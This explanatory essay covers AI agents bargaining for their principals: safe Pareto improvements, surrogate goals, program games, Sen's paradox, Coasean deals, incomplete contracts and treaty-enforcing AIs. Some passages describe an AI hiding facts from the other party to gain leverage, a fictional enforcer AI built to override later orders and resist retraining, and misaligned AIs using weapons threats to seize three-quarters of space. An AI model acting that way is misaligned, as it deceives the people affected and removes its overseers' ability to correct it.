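*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two sides that agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Ana and Ben could similarly replace their lawsuit with a simulated trial. If the simulation reaches the same verdict as a court would, each of them gets what they would have got in court and saves the legal fees. Ana can see that this is better without knowing what the archive is worth to her, because her share of it is the same either way.

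An omitted value can still cause trouble if the replacement differs from the conflict in some other respect. A real lawsuit might have kept the archive in storage for two years, long enough for Ana to remember her family's letters, whereas Ben could receive it the same afternoon after a simulated trial. The change would make both better off by their stated preferences, but Ben might pulp the letters before Ana remembers them. A clause that keeps the archive intact for two years would solve this problem, but someone would have to think of including it.

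### How hard improvements are to find

To find an improvement like the one in the Demand Game, the principals first remove the options their agents will never choose. They then look for another part of the original game that has the same shape and in which every outcome is at least as good for everybody. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether such a part exists is NP-complete, even for two players, which means that no known method is fast for every large game. The difficulty depends mostly on how many options survive the first step. If *l* out of *m* options survive, the search takes on the order of *m*^*l* steps, or about 4,000 in the Demand Game, where four of the eight options survive.

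The problem is much easier if the agents can play a symbolic version of the game, and the principals have agreed in advance what each result will stand for. For example, the two countries could agree that each agent will announce "demand" or "refrain", and that if both announce "demand", neither country will take the desert. An improvement then exists whenever the agents might otherwise reach an outcome that isn't Pareto efficient, and a computer can quickly check whether this condition holds.

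Many games offer no safe improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, generated 350,000 random games in which two players had between three and nine options each. Restricting the agents' options and changing their goals, as in the Demand Game, helped in 6.4% of the games. Symbolic games helped in 9.0%, and in 46.3% if the players could also pay each other. But in 71% of the games where symbolic play with payments helped, only one player could gain. The payoffs in these games were unrelated random numbers. Real conflicts probably offer more opportunities for safe improvement, because fighting usually destroys something both sides could have kept.

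The higher figures also require more information. In these symbolic games, the players keep their real goals, so they will play as they would have in the original game only if each person's new payoffs are a stretched or shifted copy of the old ones. Checking this takes cardinal information. The version with payments also assumes that a payment is worth exactly as much to the recipient as to the payer.

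### Surrogate goals

Ana could also change her AI's goals to limit the damage from threats. Suppose Ben's AI might threaten to pulp the letters unless Ana gives up her share of the budget. Ana could give her AI a surrogate goal, such as keeping Ben from shredding a certain box of blank paper, and make it as important to the AI as saving the letters. Her AI is then equally likely to give in to either threat, so if the blank paper is slightly cheaper to destroy, Ben's AI will threaten that instead. Ana still loses her share of the budget if her AI gives in, but if it refuses and Ben carries out the threat, she loses only blank paper.

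According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that a surrogate goal, unlike a policy of never giving in to threats, doesn't harm the other side, and that using one doesn't require working out how strong either side's bargaining position is. But the goal has to be credible. If Ben suspects that Ana's AI doesn't really care about the blank paper, he will threaten the letters instead.

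A surrogate goal also makes an AI care about something its principal doesn't value, which safety rules may forbid. DiGiovanni warns that if a developer bans AIs from changing their values without human approval, the AIs could be unable to adopt a surrogate goal when no human is available.

### When the agents play differently

The new instructions are safe only if the agents play both games the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that a game's context and the names of its options can affect what people choose, even when the payoffs are the same. Suppose fear of war would have kept both agents from demanding the desert, but Bobbesia's agent demands it once there are no armies. Aliceland then gets 0 instead of 1. AIs might well behave this way, since the framing of a choice can sway language models too. A model might also not fully follow an instruction to treat a harmless clash as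 being as bad as a war.

The assumption about bad options can fail too. Agents that expect to meet again may choose an option that looks worse in a single game, for example by staying disarmed to keep the other side's trust. Agents that can make binding commitments of their own may also choose such an option.

Even if both assumptions hold, the new instructions are certain to be better only than the original ones, and a country may prefer other instructions. For example, if Aliceland could publicly and irrevocably order its agent to demand the desert with an army, Bobbesia's best reply would be to refrain, and Aliceland would get 2. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements.

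The principals must also be able to check each other's instructions and trust that they are binding. In Dai's example of two countries that roll a die instead of going to war, the loser could attack anyway, and the loser of a simulated trial could still go to court. Contracts or an AI that both sides build to enforce their agreement might prevent this. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies a less demanding arrangement in which the players promise what they will do after each result of a symbolic game. Anyone can then see from their actions whether they kept the promise.

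It is harder to check how someone would have behaved otherwise. If conflict becomes less harmful, people have less reason to avoid it and may demand more, just as insured drivers may take less care. Ana would want to know that Ben's AI isn't demanding more because she agreed to the simulated trial, but she can't observe what it would have demanded if she had refused. DiGiovanni describes an agent that demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. Researchers haven't settled whether the other side should accept such an agent as a partner.

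Letting the AIs inspect each other's code would help with this, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that it might also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more tempting.

### Programs that read each other

Sometimes several safe improvements are available and the principals prefer different ones. If one replacement for the war gives the desert to Aliceland and another gives it to Bobbesia, choosing between them is a new bargaining problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can accept whichever improvement the other side proposes, since either is better than war. But each side would prefer that the other accommodate.

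*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for principals who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. Each principal chooses the program that seems best given their possibly mistaken beliefs about the other's program. A renegotiation program works out what would happen if both sides' original programs faced each other. If that outcome is wasteful and both sides' renegotiation programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, the original outcome stands. Because the original programs determine the outcome to be improved, nobody has to assume that agents play two different games the same way.

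The programs don't have to propose the same improvement if each has a list of acceptable ones. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that she gets the site and he gets the archive, but both their AIs demand the whole budget, and the resulting lawsuit would leave each with 30. In any efficient deal, Ana gets between 60 and 90 and Ben gets between 50 and 80, depending on how they split the budget. Ana's program can add to its list all the outcomes that give her at least 60 and Ben exactly 50, which is what he would get with none of the budget. Ben's program can add all the outcomes that give him at least 50 and Ana exactly 60. The only outcome in both sets is the one where Ana gets the site, Ben gets the archive and nobody gets the budget.

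DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, neither principal expects to lose by adding such outcomes. If both add them, each is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, which is 60 for Ana and 50 for Ben. Ana's offer is safe for her because it gives Ben no more than he would have got by conceding completely, so he has no reason to bargain harder. If she also offered him part of the budget, he might remove her favourite outcomes from his list to get it.

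The proof assumes that the programs can read each other perfectly, that the principals submit them independently, and that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. It also requires the principals to be certain that the other side's program won't become tougher in response to the extra offers, and to make those offers even when they expect to gain nothing from them.

DiGiovanni has since identified a flaw in the design. The program makes its fallback offer to any program of the same general kind, including one that bargains more aggressively because of the offer, so the other side has little to lose by demanding more. Making the offer only to programs that don't respond to it this way seems to solve the problem, but DiGiovanni's agenda leaves formal confirmation for later work. An AI might also demand more from anyone known to use safe Pareto improvements, without looking closely at their program.

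### Why the result can fall short of a merger

Ana and Ben's guaranteed deal is worth 110 in total, compared with 60 for the lawsuit. But an agent that merged their utility functions with equal weights would achieve 140, because it wouldn't waste the budget. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that no better guarantee is possible in general, even if the programs renegotiate many times and must make some progress each time. If each principal believes the other will eventually concede almost everything, both will make only tiny concessions and end up barely above the minimum.

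The guarantee can also be much weaker than in this example. If the site and the archive were also in dispute, the efficient outcomes would include one where Ben gets everything and one where Ana does. Each person's lowest efficient payoff would then be 0, so the guarantee would help only if a conflict could leave them with a payoff below 0.

A more basic limit is that a safe improvement can't take away anything a principal might have won. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with a game in which two agents can each be bold or cautious. If both are bold, their principals get −5 each, and if both are cautious, they get 1 each. If only one is bold, that agent's principal gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each agent also has a third option, which would give the principals 3 each if both chose it, but neither will because being bold is always better for its own principal than choosing it.

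A merged agent with equal weights would choose the third option for both, for a total of 6. A safe improvement can replace −5 each or 1 each with 3 each, but it cannot replace the 4–0 outcomes, because no available outcome gives one principal at least 4 and the other more than 0. If exactly one agent always turns out to be bold, and each is equally likely to be that agent, both principals get 2 on average and would gain by agreeing on 3 each. But they can know this only by estimating how their agents will play, and if each is confident of getting 4, both will refuse.

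Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a way to recover the missing value with the help of an outsider. The agents play a symbolic version of the game, and whatever the result, the principals carry out the option that gives 3 each. They then pay each other so that each has what the symbolic result would have given them. After a 4–0 result, for example, 2 of the 6 are left over. The principals have already sold the right to this surplus to the outsider and split the price equally. If the outsider pays the surplus's average value, the principals can expect the full 6 between them.

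Ana and Ben could do this without estimating how their AIs will play, since the buyer takes on that risk. The buyer must have no influence over the AIs, and the price must stay secret until the AIs have finished, because it might reveal how the buyer expects them to behave. The payments must also match what each outcome is worth to Ana and Ben in money. So to get the total a merged agent would achieve, they would have to put a price on every outcome their AIs might reach, whereas a safe improvement like the simulated trial only required them to say which of two outcomes they preferred.

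## Shared rules, rights and contracts

The simulated trial would help Ana and Ben only because they already live under a law that determines what a judge should decide. That law also lets them cooperate without examining each other's goals. If each stays off the other's land and keeps their promises, their AIs can pursue completely different aims side by side.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should want the same arrangement with AIs. In *Prefer Law To Values*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and not fear for their lives or property, and few would check how the inhabitants answer surveys about values. Once AIs are vastly more capable than people, Hanson expects us to be like someone choosing where to retire. We would have few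 skills to offer but could live well on our savings, as long as the AIs kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves.

Shared values can even be a disadvantage. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a companion post, describes the danger that richer people will outbid your descendants for scarce things such as houses with a sea view. If the rich prefer mountains, they won't compete for those houses. Likewise, Ana and Ben gain so much from trade because she mostly wants the site and he mostly wants the archive.

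Dai replied that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use law to keep the peace among themselves. They would obey our law only for our sake, and could abandon it and lose little by doing so. He concluded that working to preserve human institutions for Hanson's reason would probably be futile. He added that even if many humans survived in comfortable retirement, most of the future's potential value would probably still be lost.

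This objection is strong if the powerful AIs have all merged and humans are bystanders, but weaker if each AI is aligned with somebody. Ana's AI has reason to keep the law that protects her, and if she can't supply a utility function, it can't replace that law with a merger. The law stops protecting her only if outsiders who have merged become strong enough to ignore it, which depends on how large an advantage merging brings. One of Hanson's readers made the related point that such a law has to stop anyone from gaining that much power.

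### Boundaries and the disagreement point

Property law also affects the bargains people make under it. Critch argued in 2022 that bargaining theory lacks the concept of a boundary, meaning whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, physically or mentally. A human body, a home and a country each have one. He distinguished boundaries from arbitrary rules, though some social norms, such as minding your own business, help maintain boundaries.

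The bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 shows why boundaries matter. It picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. Doubling all of Ana's numbers would double this product for every deal and leave the choice unchanged, so nobody has to decide how to weight her numbers against Ben's. If the disagreement point is 50 each, the solution gives Ana and Ben 70 each. The product of their gains is then 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 10 × 30 = 300 for a deal worth 60 to Ana and 80 to Ben.

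Now suppose Ben can threaten to damage Ana's half, so that without a deal she would have only 30 while he still had 50. The deal worth 60 to her and 80 to him now scores 30 × 30 = 900, more than the 40 × 20 = 800 for a deal that gives them 70 each. Ben therefore gets 10 more points without carrying out the threat.

Nash wrote in 1953 that what people get without a deal can depend on what they do while negotiating. Critch gives the example of a business meeting where someone makes a serious threat and the other side reports them to the police instead of just going home. A disagreement point stays fixed only if something protects it. If Ana can always fall back on a half share that Ben can't touch, his threat is empty. His AI can respect that share without knowing what she values.

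Critch offered this as a research idea. It doesn't settle where a boundary lies when people disagree about it, and countries often go to war over such disagreements. Which half of an archive is Ana's, for example, is much harder to decide than the fairly clear question of where her body ends.

### The footpath on Ana's land

Suppose the footpath lies on Ana's land. Ben's AI has to ask her for it, and the path stays as it is until she agrees. Nobody, including Ana, needs to know what the path is worth to her. Her right also covers the bench beside the path and anything else there that she has never thought about. Ben's request reaches her when a particular change is about to happen, which is when she is most likely to remember her walks.

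Ben's AI needs only a map to respect Ana's property line, so it can leave alone things she never mentioned without having to recognise them. But the line protects only what lies inside it. If Ana loves the view from the path across Ben's site, he can block it without setting foot on her land.

The right doesn't protect her from her own AI either. If Ben offers 2 for the path and her AI believes the path is worth nothing to her, the AI will sell it unless it has to ask her first.

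Rights also block some beneficial changes. Suppose Ben wants to build a road across the path. The road would be worth 30 to him, and the path is worth 20 to Ana. If she isn't allowed to give up her right, they miss out on a combined gain of 10. If she didn't mention the path because she doesn't care about it, they miss out on the full 30. A right that protects values nobody has stated will also block many changes that would have hurt no one.

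### Sen's theorem

Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) proved that even very small rights can conflict with Pareto efficiency. His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their preferences as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
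|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd would enjoy reading the book but would enjoy Prude's discomfort at reading it even more. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

Sen looked for a rule that ranks the options for society, whatever people's preferences are, without going round in a circle. He asked that it meet two conditions:

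- If everybody prefers one option to another, society does too.
- At least two people each have some pair of options between which their own preference decides for society.

Suppose Lewd decides between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. He prefers to read it, so society must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". Prude decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it. He prefers that nobody read it, so society must rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so society must rank them in that order. The ranking is now circular, so whichever option society picks, it ranks another one higher. No rule can meet both conditions for these preferences.

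The proof doesn't depend on the book example. Suppose Ana has the right to decide between *w* and *x*, and Ben between *y* and *z*. Ana ranks the options *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* from best to worst, and Ben ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*. Ana's right puts *w* above *x*, and Ben's puts *y* above *z*. Both prefer *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*, so every option is ranked below another. If the two pairs share an option, three options are enough, as in the book example. If both people have the right to decide the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung recently proved that the conflict can remain even when people understand and describe the options differently.

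If Lewd and Prude use their rights, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, which is the only one of the three outcomes that isn't Pareto efficient. They end up there because each cares about what the other reads. If Ana and Ben cared only about what happened on their own side of the fence, their rights couldn't conflict with efficiency in this way. But many people have strong views about how others should live, and an AI that serves them faithfully will take those views into account.

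Lewd and Prude may not have lost anything worth having. A merged agent that gave enough weight to Lewd would make Prude read the book, and many people would think the agent should ignore Lewd's wish to see Prude squirm. Anyone who agrees has a reason to prefer rights to a merger, even where rights are less efficient.

The usual reply to Sen is that people can trade their rights. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Lewd and Prude agree that only Prude will read the book. Prude gives up his right not to read it, Lewd gives up his right to read it, and both prefer the result.

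This works in theory, but once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it unread. Lewd would have to watch him read it, or trust an AI to do so, and a society that enforced such contracts wouldn't seem very liberal. Gibbard, who proved the theorem about misrepresentation, suggested in 1974 that people should count as waiving a right when using it would lead to something they like less. If Prude refuses to read the book, Lewd gets it, which is the outcome Prude likes least, so he counts as waiving his right not to read it. But somebody has to know everyone's preferences to apply this rule, whereas Ana's right to her footpath was useful because nobody had to know hers.

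### Buying and selling rights

For ordinary conflicts, trading looks more promising. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute by a private deal. Ben could pay Ana 25 for the path and build his road, and each would gain 5. If Ben had owned the path from the start, Ana wouldn't have offered him enough to stop the road, so he would still have built it.

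Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, makes the optimistic case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). He expects AI agents to remove most of the transaction costs that prevent such deals today. In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent finds that entering a street costs more because a child there has asthma, and either pays the residents or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents lower their prices to clear the way. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's emissions.

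Krier's agents build a good picture of their principals from many conversations and update it as people change, though he says it will never be perfect. Ana's right avoided the need to know the path's value because nobody could sell the path. That need returns once her AI is free to sell it, because the AI has to judge when to refuse.

Making bargaining faster and easier also doesn't remove private information. Under the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, a buyer and a seller who don't know each other's valuations will still miss some worthwhile sales. The problem gets worse when a deal needs the consent of many owners. Suppose a developer would pay up to a total of 600 for the consent of ten homeowners, and each owner's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. These prices add up to less than 600 about 86% of the time, so a deal is usually worthwhile. But if the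 developer offers each owner 60, all ten will accept only about 0.6% of the time.

Krier proposes that the owners form a club. Each privately enters a minimum price, and software turns these into one offer to the developer. He argues that owners gain nothing by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price and a high minimum might prevent the deal. This is right if the price doesn't depend on what any owner enters, as with the offer of 60. If the software raises the price to meet the highest minimum, the owner who entered it gains by exaggerating. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that, under broad conditions, the chance of a deal falls towards zero as the number of owners with a veto grows.

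Another of Krier's remedies is to tax the price an owner names, so that anyone who names an absurdly high price has to keep paying tax on it. In the usual version of this tax, anybody may buy the property at the stated price. That discourages holdouts but would be bad for Ana, because if she names a price of 1 without ever having thought about the path, Ben can buy it for 1.

Krier acknowledges that the starting rights matter too. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, even if he cares a lot about clean air. Ownership can also decide who ends up with the property. Suppose Ana wouldn't sell the path for less than 20 but has only 5 in savings, and Ben's road is worth 15 to him. Ana keeps the path if she already owns it, but if Ben owns it, she can't afford to pay him not to build the road.

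Choosing people's starting rights raises the problem of choosing weights again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that trade in a perfect market maximises a weighted sum of everyone's values. The weights depend on what people owned at the start, so the values of someone who began with little get little weight. Krier regards the choice of starting rights as a constitutional question, which he would leave to existing law and democratic politics. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would give everyone an equal vote regardless of wealth.

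It isn't clear yet whether such markets would be more efficient overall. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make it easier to search, communicate and make contracts, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. One of Krier's readers noted that some effort is useful because it shows who is serious. Now that AI can tailor a job application in seconds, sending one is weak evidence of how much somebody wants the job.

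### Contracts with gaps

When Ben buys the path, the contract has to define what he bought. It lets him build a road, but it might not specify whether he can later widen it or close it to walkers. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what should happen in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an incomplete contract with an AI's reward function, which also covers only the situations its designers thought of. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

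Even simple contracts have gaps. Someone who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 hasn't said what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop, or if the peas arrive rotten. People leave gaps because they can't foresee everything, because drafting is expensive, or because a court couldn't check whether a condition was met. Sometimes they also keep quiet on purpose. If Ben's AI notices family letters in the archive before the deal, it may not mention them, because Ana would ask for more if she knew.

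The parties can fill a gap in a contract by renegotiating. Suppose Ben owns the archive when Ana remembers the letters, which are worth 50 to her and 2 to him as scrap paper. Any price between 2 and 50 would benefit both, so he can hold out for a high one. If they split the gain equally, she pays 26. But the original contract affects this price. If it had let either of them buy back personal papers for 5, she would pay 5. They could have written that clause without knowing about the letters.

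Ownership matters for the same reason, because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Economists have found that the joint value can be highest when ownership goes to the person whose decisions outside the contract affect it most. If the archive needs years of careful cataloguing that no contract can describe, and Ben would do it, he should probably own the archive. Otherwise, he might do less work for fear that Ana would claim most of the benefit later. Giving him the archive doesn't help with the letters, though.

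The parties can also leave a gap in the contract for somebody else, such as a judge, to fill later. The judge will know more than the parties did when they signed, and Ana doesn't have to pay Ben for his consent. AI judges might make this cheap enough for small disputes.

People often don't need to go to court because they already know how a court would rule or what their neighbours would think. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, and there are none when the job begins. If a vase later appears in the way, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over, but the worker walks around it because breaking it would bring a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience.

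They conjecture that AI has to learn to work out, as the worker does, what the surrounding community would expect in the case at hand. They consider giving the robot a list of norms as hopeless as writing a complete contract. For example, the vase may not matter if the boxes contain medical equipment that dying patients need, but it may matter after all if the patients believe that it is sacred.

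Norms can protect values that neither party mentioned. If most people would expect a buyer to return family letters, Ben's AI can return them without any instruction from Ana. But norms reflect what people commonly care about, so they are less likely to protect an unusual attachment unless the law also bases rights on how people behave. In England, for example, walkers can acquire a right of way over someone's land by using a path openly for twenty years, without having to show how much they enjoyed it.

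Existing norms may not cover a new situation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Levine and colleagues (2025), proposes that AIs should then aim for the agreement that the people affected would reach under the right conditions. Negotiating each agreement would take a lot of time and resources, so the AI approximates it with shortcuts that trade some accuracy for less effort. For instance, when Ben's AI finds a box of letters, it might follow a standing rule about personal papers. If it finds something more unusual, such as a stranger's diary that mentions Ana, it might work out what she and Ben would have agreed to or, if the stakes seem high, ask them.

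To predict what Ana would agree to, an AI needs some idea of what she values, so it can still be wrong about her. A mistake could do less damage than in a merger, because the AI fills one gap at a time and Ana still owns everything else. But she never consented to the agreement the AI imagined for her, and if that AI is Ben's, she may want a judge to check the agreement.

### An AI that enforces a treaty

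Krier accepts that this bargaining needs a state to enforce the contracts and to forbid things that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a deadly virus. But no higher authority can hold the state to its own promises, so a powerful government can always break them. He hopes greater transparency will make this harder.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario about the race to build superhuman AI, offers a different answer. In one ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty although neither trusts the other. They jointly design an AI, Consensus-1, whose main purpose is to enforce the treaty, and this purpose overrides any later orders or attempts to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries gradually replace their old chips with these.

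The gradual replacement makes cheating dangerous. If one country breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight 30% of its own infrastructure along with all of its opponent's. Hiding data centres wouldn't help much, because the country's own treaty-bound machines would hunt them down.

A box in *AI 2027* distinguishes two kinds of AI that the parties could build this way. One carries out a compromise between their interests, which is close to Dai's merger. The other is bound to obey an agreed treaty. The enforcer in the treaty ending is the second kind. It needs to know which resources belong to whom and what each side has promised, but not what anyone values. In principle, Ana's AI could keep learning about her, and she could correct it whenever she liked, as long as it stayed within her share.

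This arrangement would partly answer Dai's worry that AIs will be unable to merge if their principals can correct them. Ana could keep the power to correct her own AI because that power gives her no control over Ben's share. But she and Ben would both have to give up the power to correct the enforcer.

Mistakes in the treaty are then very hard to repair, and how bad they are depends on what the treaty specifies. If it assigns rights and lets the owners trade afterwards, Ana can still buy back her letters from Ben. The merged agent wouldn't have allowed a trade like that for the path. If the treaty specifies outcomes, such as what to build on the site and which papers to destroy, the enforcer will carry them out even after Ana and Ben have both changed their minds.

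Trade can't fix a starting division that gave one side almost nothing. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario by a writer working with the same team, illustrates this. Two misaligned AIs estimate they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, but they control enough weapons to do terrible harm. An AI loyal to the United States therefore agrees to let them have three-quarters of space. A new Consensus-1 enforces the split, and humanity permanently loses that share. As in the problem Critch described, the disagreement point had no protection and threats determined the terms. Many world leaders also accept the enforcer because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is.

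The events in these stories are invented. Nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably enforces a treaty, and in the 2026 scenario even the AIs that design Consensus-1 aren't entirely sure they have succeeded. If Ana's and Ben's AIs were faithful, they would at least explain the treaty honestly before anyone signed it. But they couldn't warn Ana about a clause that threatened something she had never mentioned.

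An enforcer could accept only changes that both principals approve. This would keep the treaty credible, since neither could escape it alone, and it would let them correct any mistake that hurt both. But a mistake that hurts only Ana may well benefit Ben, so she would have to offer him something in return for his consent. If the mistake gave him nearly everything, she would have little to offer.

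The treaty could also expire or begin with steps that are easy to undo. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario from the *AI 2027* team, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, they keep the whole arrangement reversible during a cautious decade of research. A similar arrangement would give Ana years to discover what the first version of the treaty left out. But if Ben knows when the treaty ends, he knows how long he has to become strong enough to demand better terms.
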